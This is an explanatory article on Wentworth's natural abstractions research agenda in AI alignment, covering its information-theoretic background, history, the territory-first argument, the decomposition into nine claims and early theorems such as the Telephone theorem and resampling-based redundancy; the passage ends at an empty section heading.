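# The natural abstractions agenda in AI alignment: its claims, theorems and critics

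## Background: abstractions, hidden variables and measures of information

The natural abstractions agenda is a line of research in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, began it around 2020, and David Lorell later joined the work. Its central idea, the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, is that the world has small, useful summaries and that many kinds of minds, including artificial ones, come to use the same summaries. If this is true, an AI system could end up with many of the concepts people have, and people would have a better chance of finding those concepts inside it.

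In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of a detailed system that discards most of the information and keeps what is useful for some predictions. For example, no one can follow every electron moving through a computer's chips, but an engineer who follows only the voltages at various points can usually predict what the computer will do almost as well as if they had. The exact voltages can be discarded too. In the example from Wentworth's *Public Static* (2020), 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical zero. The engineer can then treat the chip as a set of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. A table with four rows is enough to describe this behavior, without any details of the gate's metal and silicon.

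These summaries sometimes fail. Noise in a wire is occasionally large enough to turn a zero into a one, and the gate then gives the wrong output. The theory therefore uses probabilities instead of the exact rules of ordinary algebra.

According to Wentworth, throwing away so much detail does little harm because noise destroys detail over distance. When somebody types "4+3" and presses enter, the exact voltages in the chip's arithmetic unit matter to components within a few microns. Further away, noise has wiped out everything about them except the numbers that go in and come out, so somebody who only wants to know what will appear on the monitor can ignore the rest.

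Wentworth points out that any description could be called a good abstraction for whichever questions it happens to answer. Someone or something therefore has to settle which questions count, and this leads to the main dispute about the agenda, which is whether good summaries belong to the world or to the mind that uses them. In *What is Abstraction?* (2019), Wentworth called natural abstractions "a property of the territory", meaning the world itself rather than anyone's map of it. A reader objected that "ideas are in the mind", and that different sets of ideas suit different observations. The computer example partly supports both views. Voltages lose their detail over a few microns no matter who is looking, but a technician hunting for a faulty transistor needs the details that a programmer ignores. Another reader, commenting on Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021),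 separated a "useful abstraction hypothesis", on which good summaries exist, from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis", on which there is one natural set that people and AI systems share. The unique version would make alignment much easier, but it is far more open to doubt than the useful version, which is hard to deny.

### Probability and information

The agenda's theorems use a few terms from probability and information theory, and one example illustrates most of them. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, cannot tell which it is, and flips it twice.

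A **random variable** is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. For the roll of a fair die the whole description is

P(X = x) = 1/6 for each face x.

In the bag example, the two flips are random variables, X1 and X2, and the coin's identity is a third, Λ (capital lambda).

Two variables are **conditionally independent** given a third if, once one knows the third, neither tells anything more about the other:

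P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).

Before the first flip, the chance of heads is 50%. If the first flip comes up heads, the chance of heads on the second rises to 82%, because the first flip is evidence about which coin came out of the bag. But if the person already knows it is the 90% coin, the chance of heads on the second flip is 90% whatever the first result. The flips are related only through Λ, the choice of coin. Wentworth expects roughly the same pattern in chips, where the exact voltages of components that are far apart should be about independent, given their digital values.

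**Entropy** measures uncertainty, here in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits. The 90% coin has only 0.47 bits because its result is easier to guess. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The identity of the drawn coin starts with 1 bit of entropy and has 0.47 bits left after one flip and 0.26 after two. Y is a function of X when H(Y | X) is zero, and nearly a function of X when H(Y | X) is small. Much of the theory deals with the approximate case.

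**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The two flips share 0.32 bits. Given the identity of the coin they share none, which is conditional independence again in other words.

The **KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for the true one, P:

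D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

The divergence is 0.53 bits per flip when the 90% coin is treated as fair and 0.74 when a fair coin is treated as the 90% coin, so the order of P and Q matters. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use this quantity to measure approximation error in *Natural Latents*. They write down the distribution that would hold if a condition were exactly true, and count the condition as true to within ε (epsilon) if the real distribution's divergence from that one is at most ε. If the condition is that the two flips from the bag are independent, the error is 0.32 bits, the same as their mutual information. If the condition is that Y is a function of X, the error is H(Y | X). An exact theorem about coins can then become an approximate theorem about messier things, such as chips, provided that the errors stay small through the proof.

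A **sufficient statistic** is a summary T of some data that keeps everything the data reveal about a chosen target:

P(Λ | X) = P(Λ | T(X)).

If the drawn coin is flipped 1,000 times, the number of heads contains all the evidence about which coin it is, and the order of the flips adds nothing. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences but only 1,001 possible counts, so the count is a drastic summary that loses nothing relevant. Such a summary is called a sufficient statistic, and it is probably the closest idea in classical statistics to an abstraction. It also has the same limitation, since a statistic is sufficient only for a particular target, and here a person chose the target.

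A **Markov chain** is a sequence in which each step depends on the past only through the step just before it:

P(M3 | M2, M1) = P(M3 | M2).

Imagine that the result of a fair coin flip passes down a line of people, each of whom mishears it one time in ten and repeats what they heard. If you know what the second person said, the original flip tells you nothing more about what the third will say. After one listener 0.53 bits of information about the flip survive, after two 0.32, and after ten less than a hundredth of a bit. (The bag is a Markov chain as well, running from the first flip through the coin to the second flip, which is why 0.32 turns up again.)

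The last distinction is between an **observable**, a variable that an agent's model makes predictions about, and a **latent**, a variable that the model posits to explain the observables. A latent is the hidden variable of this section's title. The predictions come from averaging over it:

P(X) = Σ P(λ) · P(X | λ), summing over the values λ of the latent.

The flips are observables and the identity of the coin is a latent. The probability of two heads in a row is ½ · 0.81 + ½ · 0.01, or 41%.

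A second person who has never heard of the bag could keep a table of probabilities: 41% for two heads, 41% for two tails, and 9% for each mixed result. This person would predict the pair of flips equally well without representing two kinds of coin. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, has a similar case, in which Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die while Bob models the same numbers with a big neural network. Wentworth and Lorell connect the problem with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularised the point that models can agree on every testable prediction and still differ radically in their internal structure. Agreement about the data is therefore not enough to give two minds the same concepts. In these terms, the dispute over world and mind is about the conditions under which different agents who predict the same observables must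 end up with matching latents.

All these measures ignore how much computation it takes to use the information. A reader of *What is Abstraction?* asked whether a summary would still be an abstraction if someone encrypted it so that finding the key meant solving a very hard problem. The encrypted summary would still contain all the information in principle. Wentworth replied that the early posts generally ignored computational limits, in effect assuming unlimited computing power. This is a large idealisation, since no real mind has unlimited computing power. He expected that a version of probability theory with computational limits would give a similar notion of abstraction.

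### History and people

Wentworth came to the subject from biology and finance. In a May 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it gathered information and made decisions, but model it with systems of equations that contain no goals or beliefs. Financial markets posed a similar puzzle. Even ideal markets need not behave like a single agent with consistent preferences, although economists' theorems seemed to imply that any market nobody can exploit must do so. Wentworth wanted a principled way to get from the low-level description to the high-level one, and saw the same need in neural networks, which are just as opaque.

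*What is Abstraction?* appeared on LessWrong in late 2019. A series of posts followed in 2020, including *Public Static* in June, which was written for newcomers. In April 2021 Wentworth announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its "holy grail" was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm to reliably find the abstractions in an environment and put them in a standard format. Nobody has built one. Much of the work that followed was theoretical, including an August 2021 theorem about which information survives over long distances.

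By 2023 the posts were numerous and hard to follow, partly because Wentworth gave most definitions and proofs only informally. On 16 March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long distillation and critique, in which they split the hypothesis into separate claims and examined which of them the theorems support. The critique became a standard introduction to the subject. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* index page also lists dozens of posts by other people that extend or attack the idea.

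The mathematics took its present form on 27 December 2023, when Wentworth and Lorell posted their first full treatment of natural latents, which are latents that meet two conditions meant to make them translatable between agents. The paper *Natural Latents* followed in September 2025. A month earlier, they had announced another result, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw that invalidated the proof. Lorell posted a new proof, found with the help of large language models and checked by computer, on 11 August 2026.

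*The Plan* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly status reports, calls natural latents a "major foothold" that took up most of 2023 and 2024. The focus since then has been the search for the next one. The report describes two ways to search. One is to start from physical systems and ask which summaries suit them; the other is to start from trained neural networks and ask what they have in common. Wentworth considers the second much less developed.

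Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research up to 2025, estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on the agenda. Besides Wentworth and Lorell, it names Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, whose theory of condensation is a separate attempt to say when agents arrive at matching concepts. A former manager of the communications team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, began working with Wentworth full time in January 2026, at first mostly learning and writing down his unpublished ideas. Robert Adragna has studied the hypothesis's background assumptions on a winter fellowship with Dovetail, a research group in the theory of agents. Interest among other people seems to have fallen. Looking back on the 2023 critique, one of its authors had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than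 when the critique came out.

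## The case that the world itself picks out abstractions

The best argument for natural abstractions starts with a gas in a box. The molecules collide with one another and the walls, and someone wants to predict their motion. Wentworth often returns to this example because nearly everything in it is a fact about the gas rather than the observer. In *The Plan*, he calls this kind of argument "territory-first".

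### The gas in a box

Collisions magnify errors. In *a primer on chaos* Wentworth shows this with a row of billiard balls, each of radius R, whose centres are a distance L apart. A player shoots along the row with a tiny error in the angle, Δθ. When the first ball reaches the second it is about L·Δθ off course, so it hits the second ball off-centre and sends it away with an error of roughly

(L / 2R) · Δθ.

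Each collision multiplies the error by L/2R, so after n collisions it is about (L/2R)ⁿ · Δθ. If the balls are well spaced, the error grows exponentially. It grows even faster when balls collide at random angles.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* uses realistic dimensions for a pinball that travels 5 centimetres between bounces off disks with a radius of 2 centimetres. Each bounce makes the uncertainty about the ball's path at least five times larger, so an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to about the size of a disk in 12 bounces. Predicting each further bounce therefore requires another 2.3 bits of precision in the first measurement. An instrument a million times more precise would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces, and molecules in ordinary air collide billions of times a second. A superintelligence has the same problem, because reasoning cannot supply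 digits that its instruments did not measure.

A few quantities escape. Collisions pass energy from one molecule to another but leave the total alone, and they change neither the number of molecules nor the size of the box. An error in someone's estimate of the total energy stays as small as it was at the start. So after a short time the best forecast for any one molecule is that it could be anywhere in the box with equal probability, and that its velocity v follows the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution:

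P(v) ∝ exp(−m v² / 2kT).

Here m is the molecule's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, which for the simplest gases equals 2E/(3Nk), where E is the total energy and N the number of molecules. The whole forecast comes from the energy, number of molecules and volume. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all arrive at these three numbers or something equivalent.

Nate Soares thinks poorly of Wentworth's technical results but independently arrived at much the same hope. He illustrates it with the problem of predicting the velocity of one numbered particle in a gas, particle 57, after a long time. Someone learning physics can keep improving their prediction until they reach the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. After that, they can do better only by simulating the gas's entire history from nearly perfect knowledge of its initial state. Becoming a little smarter would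 not reveal a further quantity, "double-energy", that predicts the velocity better. For Soares, the important line is between superintelligence and omniscience, and humans who know statistical mechanics are on the same side of it as a superintelligence.

The laws of motion for ideal balls work equally well backwards, so strictly speaking no information disappears, but it does become useless. A position has endless decimal digits, and a measurement gives only the first few. As the balls collide, later and later digits start to affect where the balls go, and what the observer knew at the start turns into knowledge of how the early digits relate to the late ones. Wentworth compares this to being told only that two secretly flipped coins match, which gives a full bit of information about the pair but none about either coin.

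The information that survives is still enough for a good deal of physics. For example, ten balls are bouncing around a table. Someone adds ten more at rest, then slowly shrinks the table to half its area. Nobody can tell where a given ball will be, but the average energy per ball is easy to work out. The new balls halve it, and the shrinking table roughly doubles it again. The starting positions make almost no difference to this average.

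Wentworth qualifies this with an example in which the table has a small pressure pad that releases more balls when hit. The final energy then depends on whether a ball hits the pad, which chaos makes unpredictable. He therefore makes a weaker general claim, that anything predictable about the far future can be predicted from the conserved quantities alone. With the pad, those quantities give only a probability for each possible final energy, but an observer who is even slightly unsure of the starting positions cannot do better.

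None of this proves that anything other than a gas behaves the same way, but *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* gives one reason to expect it. Take a function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, chosen at random from all such functions. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits knows less than a quadrillionth of a bit about the output. The missing bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, and because a separate coin flip set the output for each one, almost exactly half of those outputs are 1. Nearly all functions with many inputs are like this, so quantities that stay predictable when some inputs are missing are rare. Every real observer is missing some inputs, so they all have to choose from the same small set of quantities.

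The hope is that human concepts in general, including trees and windows, work something like energy does in the gas. Soares calls this a wild hope, and it is certainly a big step, because a gas at equilibrium has a short list of conserved quantities and no physical law conserves objects like windows.

### A mouse and a cat

Chan, Lang and Jenner, in their 2023 distillation, illustrate this step with a mouse running away from a cat. Each hair on the cat moves in its own way, but noise swamps the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. The effects of the cat's position and direction last, so the mouse needs to know those two things and can ignore the hairs.

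One worry is that useful summaries depend on what one wants. The main reply is that most goals concern things some way off, and only a little information about a thing travels that far. A dog chasing a cat and an owner trying to get it into a carrier have different goals, but both need the cat's position and direction. Someone interested in one particular hair would have to get very close to the cat.

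Wentworth extended the argument from prediction to action in his AXRP interview. An agent that wants to change something far away can do so only through influences that reach that far, so it has to care about the same summaries as an agent that only observes. The argument would not apply to an agent that cared about nothing outside one cubic centimetre, but Wentworth answers that such agents are mostly not the ones people have reason to worry about.

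### Nine separate claims

In 2021 Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims. The first, "abstractability", is that the information about a system that is relevant far away from it fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second, "human-compatibility", is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. The third, "convergence", is that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries. He considered the first two claims empirical and the third more mathematical, though he expected to need experiments to find out which theorems to prove.

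Chan, Lang and Jenner divided it more finely, after checking their understanding with Wentworth. They begin with a background claim and separate two hypotheses, either of which could be accepted without the other. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, where a cognitive system is anything that models its surroundings in order to predict or act. The Redundant Information Hypothesis proposes that these abstractions are, mathematically, functions of information that is repeated across many parts of the world.

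| Claim | Content | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The universe abstracts well | Empirical |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions | Empirical, with theorems possible for some kinds of system |
| 1b | These abstractions form a roughly discrete set | Empirical, with theorems possible |
| 1c | Most general-purpose systems can learn all of them | Empirical, with theorems possible |
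| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use them | Empirical |
| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | A proposed definition, to compare with real concepts |
| 2b | Mathematics can make "redundant information" precise | Mathematical |
| 2c | Most information in our universe is not redundant | Empirical |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons for this | Physical, with proofs for idealised systems |

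Hardly anyone disputes claim 0. Wentworth illustrates it with early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled. Billions of variables could matter, including the slope, the weight and material of the sled, the weather and the phase of the moon, but controlling perhaps a dozen of them gives a consistent speed. Similarly, a water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, yet six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid. If the world were not like this, science and everyday tasks would hardly be possible.

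### Universality

Claim 1a rules out the possibility that each mind throws away different parts of the world and keeps whatever it likes. One system might track a rotating gear's angle and speed, another its mass, and another its temperature, but none of them tracks the exact thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth went further and described a single "global ontology" for an environment, from which each agent takes, or at least estimates, some part.

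The boldest part of claim 1a is the word "most", because the claim doesn't specify which systems it covers. Asked in a 2022 interview which agents he had in mind, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address the question. By the time of the distillation, his working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Brains and neural networks both fit this description because they have many parts working at once and result from a series of small improvements. Evolution produced brains this way, and neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their internal numbers to reduce errors.

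The restriction is there because good performance is not enough to produce shared concepts. A system could encrypt its inputs, work on what looks like noise, and decrypt the result. It could behave perfectly, and nobody would find a concept of a gear inside it. Wentworth expects selection to rule out such designs, because a step-by-step process favours solutions that still work after small changes to their parameters or data. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how minds arise and does not follow from the physics of gases. Relying on selection also narrows the claim, since a process that takes only small steps may never reach some useful concepts. Wentworth therefore places natural abstractions between concepts that many agents would find useful and concepts that a task strictly requires.

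Claim 1a is hard to refute until someone defines the class of systems it covers. One reader of the distillation complained that whenever two systems failed to share a concept, a defender could always reply that the hypothesis is only about most systems.

Claim 1b is probably the boldest of the nine. Call the gear's rotational speed ω and its temperature T. One agent could track these two quantities separately. Another could track only the product ω·T, a third only ω²·T, and so on through every combination of the form

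ω^α · T^β

for any real numbers α and β. There is a continuous range of these mixtures, each of which keeps slightly different information. Two agents with different mixtures would both know something about the gear and yet have no concept in common. According to claim 1b this does not happen: most systems use speed and temperature, or something very close to them, and leave the mixtures alone. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow for some blurring, because agents with different values and surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of a concept, but the blurring has to be small enough that neighbouring concepts stay distinct.

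The gas example shows which information survives, but not how to represent it, since anyone who knows the number of molecules can use energy or temperature equally well. *The Plan* lists the question of which representations are natural among the unsolved problems.

Still, there is a reason to keep the gear's rotation and heat as separate concepts. The next gear responds to the rotation, and the surrounding oil responds to the heat. An agent that stored only ω·T could not recover either one, so it would predict both the next gear and the oil badly. Wentworth and Lorell's later work uses a similar idea, separating a summary into components by checking which physical chunks of the system each component belongs to. This seems to be the right kind of argument for claim 1b, although it works only where parts of the world respond to different things.

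Even a discrete set of abstractions would be of limited use if each kind of mind learned a different few of them. Claim 1c is meant to rule this out: general-purpose minds can learn any natural abstraction once it becomes relevant to them, just as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept after seeing it a few times. If so, the concepts of a very capable AI system would not be fundamentally alien to people, even where people do not yet have them. The exception is that a larger mind may follow more detail than a human brain can hold. That exception could cover a lot, and it makes claim 1c one of the more daring claims. Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, has doubted both 1b and 1c, suggesting that there may be too many similar natural abstractions or that AI systems may learn too few of them.

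Claim 1d puts humans and machine-learning models in the class. It does not imply that people already use every natural abstraction, or that every human concept is natural. Wentworth mentions politics, where social pressure can keep a bad abstraction in use. The claim is fairly safe for humans, at least with ordinary objects, but riskier for machine-learning models, and alignment needs it to hold for the models. There are some encouraging cases, such as trees in image generators and human chess concepts in the game-playing system AlphaZero, but only experiments can show how common they are.

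### What children's first words suggest

Some of the evidence for universality comes from how quickly children learn words. Show a baby an apple, say "apple", and after one or two examples the baby more or less has the word. Wentworth thinks this should surprise people more than it does. Suppose that what the baby sees is an image of one million bits, and that a word could in principle stand for any set of such images. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and therefore

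2^(2^1,000,000)

possible meanings. A yes-or-no example ("this is an apple", "that isn't") carries at most one bit, so a baby who started with no preference among these meanings would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. That number has more than 300,000 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

Ten yes-or-no examples can single out one meaning from at most 1,024. A child who learns a word from so few examples must already have a short list of candidate meanings, or at least a strong preference for a few of them. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, suggest that children sort the things they see into groups before they hear the words, and then only have to learn which word belongs to which group. The candidate meanings must also be similar from person to person, because language would not work if two listeners who heard that the fox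 jumped didn't mostly take it to mean the same thing.

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still dispute where the short list of candidate concepts comes from. Someone who points at an apple could also mean fruit, the stem, or that particular variety. Psychologists who study word learning have found that children narrow the options using conceptual, linguistic and social skills, so the list comes partly from the child's own abilities and from the people doing the pointing. Children also all have human brains, and Chan, Lang and Jenner regard similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general. The argument is therefore strong evidence that people share a small stock of candidate concepts, but much weaker evidence that those concepts come from the world itself.

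### Redundancy

The Redundant Information Hypothesis is an attempt to describe that stock without mentioning minds. In the gear example, a small patch of metal 2 centimetres from the axis moves at an average of 10 centimetres per second. Dividing speed by distance gives a rotation of 5 radians per second. A patch on the other side, 4 centimetres out, moves at 20 centimetres per second and gives the same answer. The rotation is highly redundant information because we can calculate it from any patch, whereas we can't work out the velocity of a single atom from a distant patch.

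Claim 2a is that all natural abstractions are functions of redundant information of this kind. The temperature of a gas fits this claim well. A thermometer touches only a tiny fraction of the molecules, but people trust it to give the temperature of the whole gas because every sizeable portion carries the same information. The claim also relaxes the requirement of strict conservation, since a property can be redundant without any law of physics preserving it forever. Windows and trees could therefore qualify as natural abstractions too.

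Claim 2a says that natural abstractions are redundant, not that everything redundant is a natural abstraction. Speed (ω) and temperature (T) are both redundant, so their product ω·T is too, and redundancy cannot explain why people find the product unnatural. Claim 1b has to explain that separately. Numbers are also an awkward case. A reader of the distillation pointed to a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor and asked where "three" was, since none of the objects reveals it alone. Claim 2a fits physical properties well, but it is fairly bold because it has to cover every natural concept to be true.

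Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident in claim 2b than in most of the others. That claim concerned two specific definitions of redundancy, one based on repeatedly redrawing variables at random and the other on the smallest latent that makes the observables independent. If both definitions failed, the general idea could still hold under a better one.

The hypothesis needs Claim 2c because if nearly all information were redundant, it would be trivial that natural abstractions are redundant too. A gear, for example, has a few properties that can be learned from any patch of it, and an immense number of atomic details that hardly anything else records. Claim 2c is an empirical claim, and a safe one for ordinary matter.

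The explanation for it, claim 2d, has three parts. Physical influences are local, so information about one atom's motion can reach a distant place only through everything in between. Each step adds noise from things nobody is tracking. Chaos then amplifies the noise, so the information is lost within a fairly short distance. All of this is close to textbook physics. The only bold part is the suggestion that these mechanisms account for most of the loss.

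Distance also depends on direction. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth replied that the episode would be redundant throughout the cone of air in front of its antenna and absent elsewhere, much as information about a gear's speed stays mostly within the gear. The theory needs agents to agree on which things are near one another, and Wentworth is generally willing to assume that they do. Given that assumption, redundancy and faithful transmission go together, because information that reaches many distant places must have passed almost intact through each layer on the way, so every layer carries it.

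## First theorems: what survives distance and resampling

Between 2021 and 2023, Wentworth tried to define exactly what it means for information to travel a long way and to be recorded in many places, and to prove that these seemingly different kinds of information lead to the same summaries. Some of his arguments later became full proofs, others remained sketches, and one failed.

### The Telephone theorem

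A message whispered down the line in the children's game of Telephone usually comes out garbled, but its length may survive because people tend to repeat roughly as much as they heard. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth treats any physical influence that travels a long way like this game. For example, a toaster's heat reaches a thermometer across the room through many thin layers of air, each affecting the next.

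Call the state of the toaster X0 and the states of the successive layers X1, X2 and so on. If each layer affects only the next one, they form a Markov chain. Someone who measures layer t in order to learn about the toaster doesn't need to keep the whole measurement. It is enough to keep the probability of each possible state of the toaster, given what they measured:

f_t(X_t) = P(X0 | X_t).

This is a sufficient statistic for X0. It is also a minimal one, because anyone who has a different sufficient statistic can calculate these probabilities from it. The theorem is that, as t grows, f_t(X_t) converges to a limit, f∞. (The convergence is "in probability": for any margin, however small, the chance that the summary is further than that from its limit shrinks to zero.)

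The proof starts from the fact that a step in the chain can lose information about X0 but cannot add any, since everything that reaches a layer came through the layer before it:

I(X0; X1) ≥ I(X0; X2) ≥ I(X0; X3) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A finite quantity that only falls, and cannot go below zero, has to level off. So for any small number ε there is a point in the chain after which the total loss still to come is less than ε, no matter how many more steps follow. Between layer t and a later layer t+k, the loss is

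I(X0; X_t) − I(X0; X_{t+k}) = I(X0; X_t | X_{t+k}) < ε.

The two sides are equal because X_{t+k} tells nothing about X0 to someone who already knows X_t. The term on the right of the equals sign is what layer t would still reveal about the toaster to someone who knew only the later layer. If that is almost nothing, the two layers must give almost the same probabilities:

P(X0 | X_t) = P(X0 | X_t, X_{t+k}) ≈ P(X0 | X_{t+k}).

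The summaries from all sufficiently late layers therefore agree with one another as closely as anyone likes, and a sequence with that property converges.

For example, suppose a chain starts with X0, a pair of fair coin flips that we call the clean bit and the noisy bit. Each step copies the clean bit perfectly and copies the noisy bit with a 10% chance of flipping it. After t steps, the noisy bit has its original value with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8^t.

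| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit is still right | Bits from the clean bit | Bits from the noisy bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 66% | 1 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 1 | 0.008 | 1.008 |
| Limit | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who reads "1, 1" after one step assigns 90% probability to the flips having been "1, 1" and 10% to "1, 0". After ten steps the split is 55 to 45, and it keeps approaching 50 to 50. In the limit, the summary contains only the value of the clean bit. After step ten, the chain can lose only 0.008 more bits, which corresponds to the ε in the proof.

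Wentworth concludes that over long distances information is roughly all or nothing. Whatever the later steps do not preserve almost perfectly will eventually disappear. He calls the thing that carries the surviving information a deterministic constraint, meaning a quantity that anyone can calculate from each layer and that comes out equal in neighbouring layers:

f_t(X_t) = f_{t+1}(X_{t+1}).

In the box of gas, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, and the constraints are the conserved quantities.

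The equality has to hold only in the limit. In the two-bit chain it never holds exactly, since the 90% becomes 82% at the next step and then 76%. A more interesting case is one in which every single copy is imperfect and the information survives anyway. Suppose that someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one and throws the old one away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut is off by about σ, say 1 millimetre. No string exactly matches its parent, but the average length hardly changes from one generation to the next, because the errors are independent and mostly cancel. The tenth generation has 1,024 strings, and their average typically differs from that of the ninth by only 0.03 millimetres. After n generations, the total error in the average is about

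σ · √(1 − 2⁻ⁿ),

which never exceeds σ. The whole endless process blurs the original length no more than a single measurement would.

In what they called an uncharitable summary, a reader of the post argued that the mathematics is close to tautological, since the probabilities of X0 given X_t obviously contain everything that X_t reveals about X0, and a chain cannot keep losing information for ever. The reader suspected that Wentworth wanted something more specific in place of these probabilities, such as a temperature or an average, and saw no general way to find it. This criticism seems fair. The theorem guarantees that a limiting summary exists, but to write it down someone would already need to know how the far-off air depends on the toaster. The theorem does give a hint about where to look, because searching for a quantity that neighbouring layers share is much easier than calculating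 probabilities across a whole room.

The same reader pointed out that the theorem keeps the thing to be predicted, X0, fixed and moves the observer further away. It doesn't follow that one summary of a nearby object is enough to predict everything far from it. The summary may also depend on the choice of layers. One series of layers might spread upwards from the toaster through the air and another downwards through the kitchen counter. If the two carried different information, the toaster would have a different summary for each.

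Wentworth proved the theorem informally. Lawrence Chan's formal proof, written for the 2023 distillation, covers variables that are discrete or have a probability density. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth described the theorem as his main foundation for the mathematics of natural abstraction over the previous year and a half.

### Redundancy as what survives resampling

The strings carry information a long way only because there are so many of them. Wentworth noticed that the theorem depended on redundancy of this sort, and in February 2022 he proposed a definition of redundant information that doesn't mention layers or distance. It uses a procedure called resampling on a set of variables X1, X2, …, Xn:

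1. Draw a starting value for every variable from their joint distribution.
2. Pick one variable at random and throw its value away.
3. Draw a new value for it from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a very long time.

Write X for all the starting values together and X′ for all the final ones. The amount of redundant information in the system is whatever the final values still reveal about the starting ones:

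redundant information = I(X; X′).

The procedure is Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated distribution. Statisticians normally want the starting values to stop affecting the samples as soon as possible, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information about them that persists.

If several variables record the same fact, throwing one away does not lose the fact, because the others still record it. In the spinning gear, redrawing the atoms in one small patch changes the patch's vibrations but not its rotation, since the other patches still determine the rotation. If the variables are many people's genomes, a redrawn genome will still contain any stretch of DNA that everybody shares. If 10% of the people carry a mutation, the new genome will have it with roughly 10% probability.

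The simplest case has two variables, a coin flip and a note of the result. If the note is always right, each redraw restores the old value and no information is lost. Suppose instead that the note is wrong 10% of the time, and we alternately redraw the coin given the note and the note given the latest coin. Each redraw is then a copy with a 10% chance of error, as in the noisy-bit example, and after ten redraws only about a hundredth of a bit of information about the starting values remains.

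Most real records contain some errors, so in a finite system resampling will usually erase all the information eventually. In a large system, though, that can take an extremely long time. For example, a stick might be measured n times, each time with an error of about 1 millimetre. Redrawing the stick's length given the measurements moves it by about 1/√n millimetres, and redrawing the measurements given the length moves their average about as far. With a million measurements, 100 rounds of this shift the length by around a hundredth of a millimetre. With only 100 measurements, 10,000 rounds shift it by more than a centimetre. Wentworth therefore worked with infinitely many variables, which critics later held against all these results. The answer can then depend on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first, a technical question he left open and hoped a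 mathematician would resolve.

The link to distance goes as follows. Arrange the variables into layers B1, B2, B3 and so on that do not overlap and that form a Markov chain, and let f∞ be the limiting summary from the Telephone theorem. Any single variable lies in one layer at most. Redrawing it leaves every layer further out exactly as it was, and those outer layers are enough to work out f∞, so f∞ stays the same. Since this is true for every variable, f∞ survives resampling. If F(X) = P(X′ | X) stands for everything about the starting values that resampling preserves, then

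f∞ = G(F(X))

for some function G that depends on the choice of layers. F does not depend on that choice. The summary that travels up through the air and the one that travels down through the counter would both be parts of a single F, which removes the awkward dependence on layers.

Chan, Lang and Jenner presented this argument as a sketch and were not sure that it could be turned into a proof. A proof would require defining X′ precisely for infinitely many variables. It would also require showing that every quantity that resampling leaves unchanged is a function of F, which the sketch assumes.

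Wentworth had argued for something stronger. In the gear, each patch of metal directly affects only the patches next to it. He claimed that this remains true of the resampled system given what resampling preserves, so that after setting aside the gear's rotation, the remaining vibrations would still interact only between neighbours. He then applied the Telephone theorem to those vibrations and concluded that distant patches are independent given the rotation. This would let someone study one patch in detail without modelling the rest of the gear. But the proof that resampling keeps interactions local turned out to be wrong. The sketch above doesn't need that step, but it implies only that F contains whatever travels far, not that distant parts are independent given F.

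Soares had a different worry, that the definition might be circular when applied to objects such as windows. To apply it, one would forget everything about a particular window and see which of its properties one could recover from the other windows, such as its usual height and tint. But this requires already knowing which things are windows. He wasn't sure how serious the problem was. Wentworth treats sorting things into groups as a separate task that a mind carries out alongside summarising them, so the definition can't pick out a concept like "window" on its own.

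### The smallest latent that does the job

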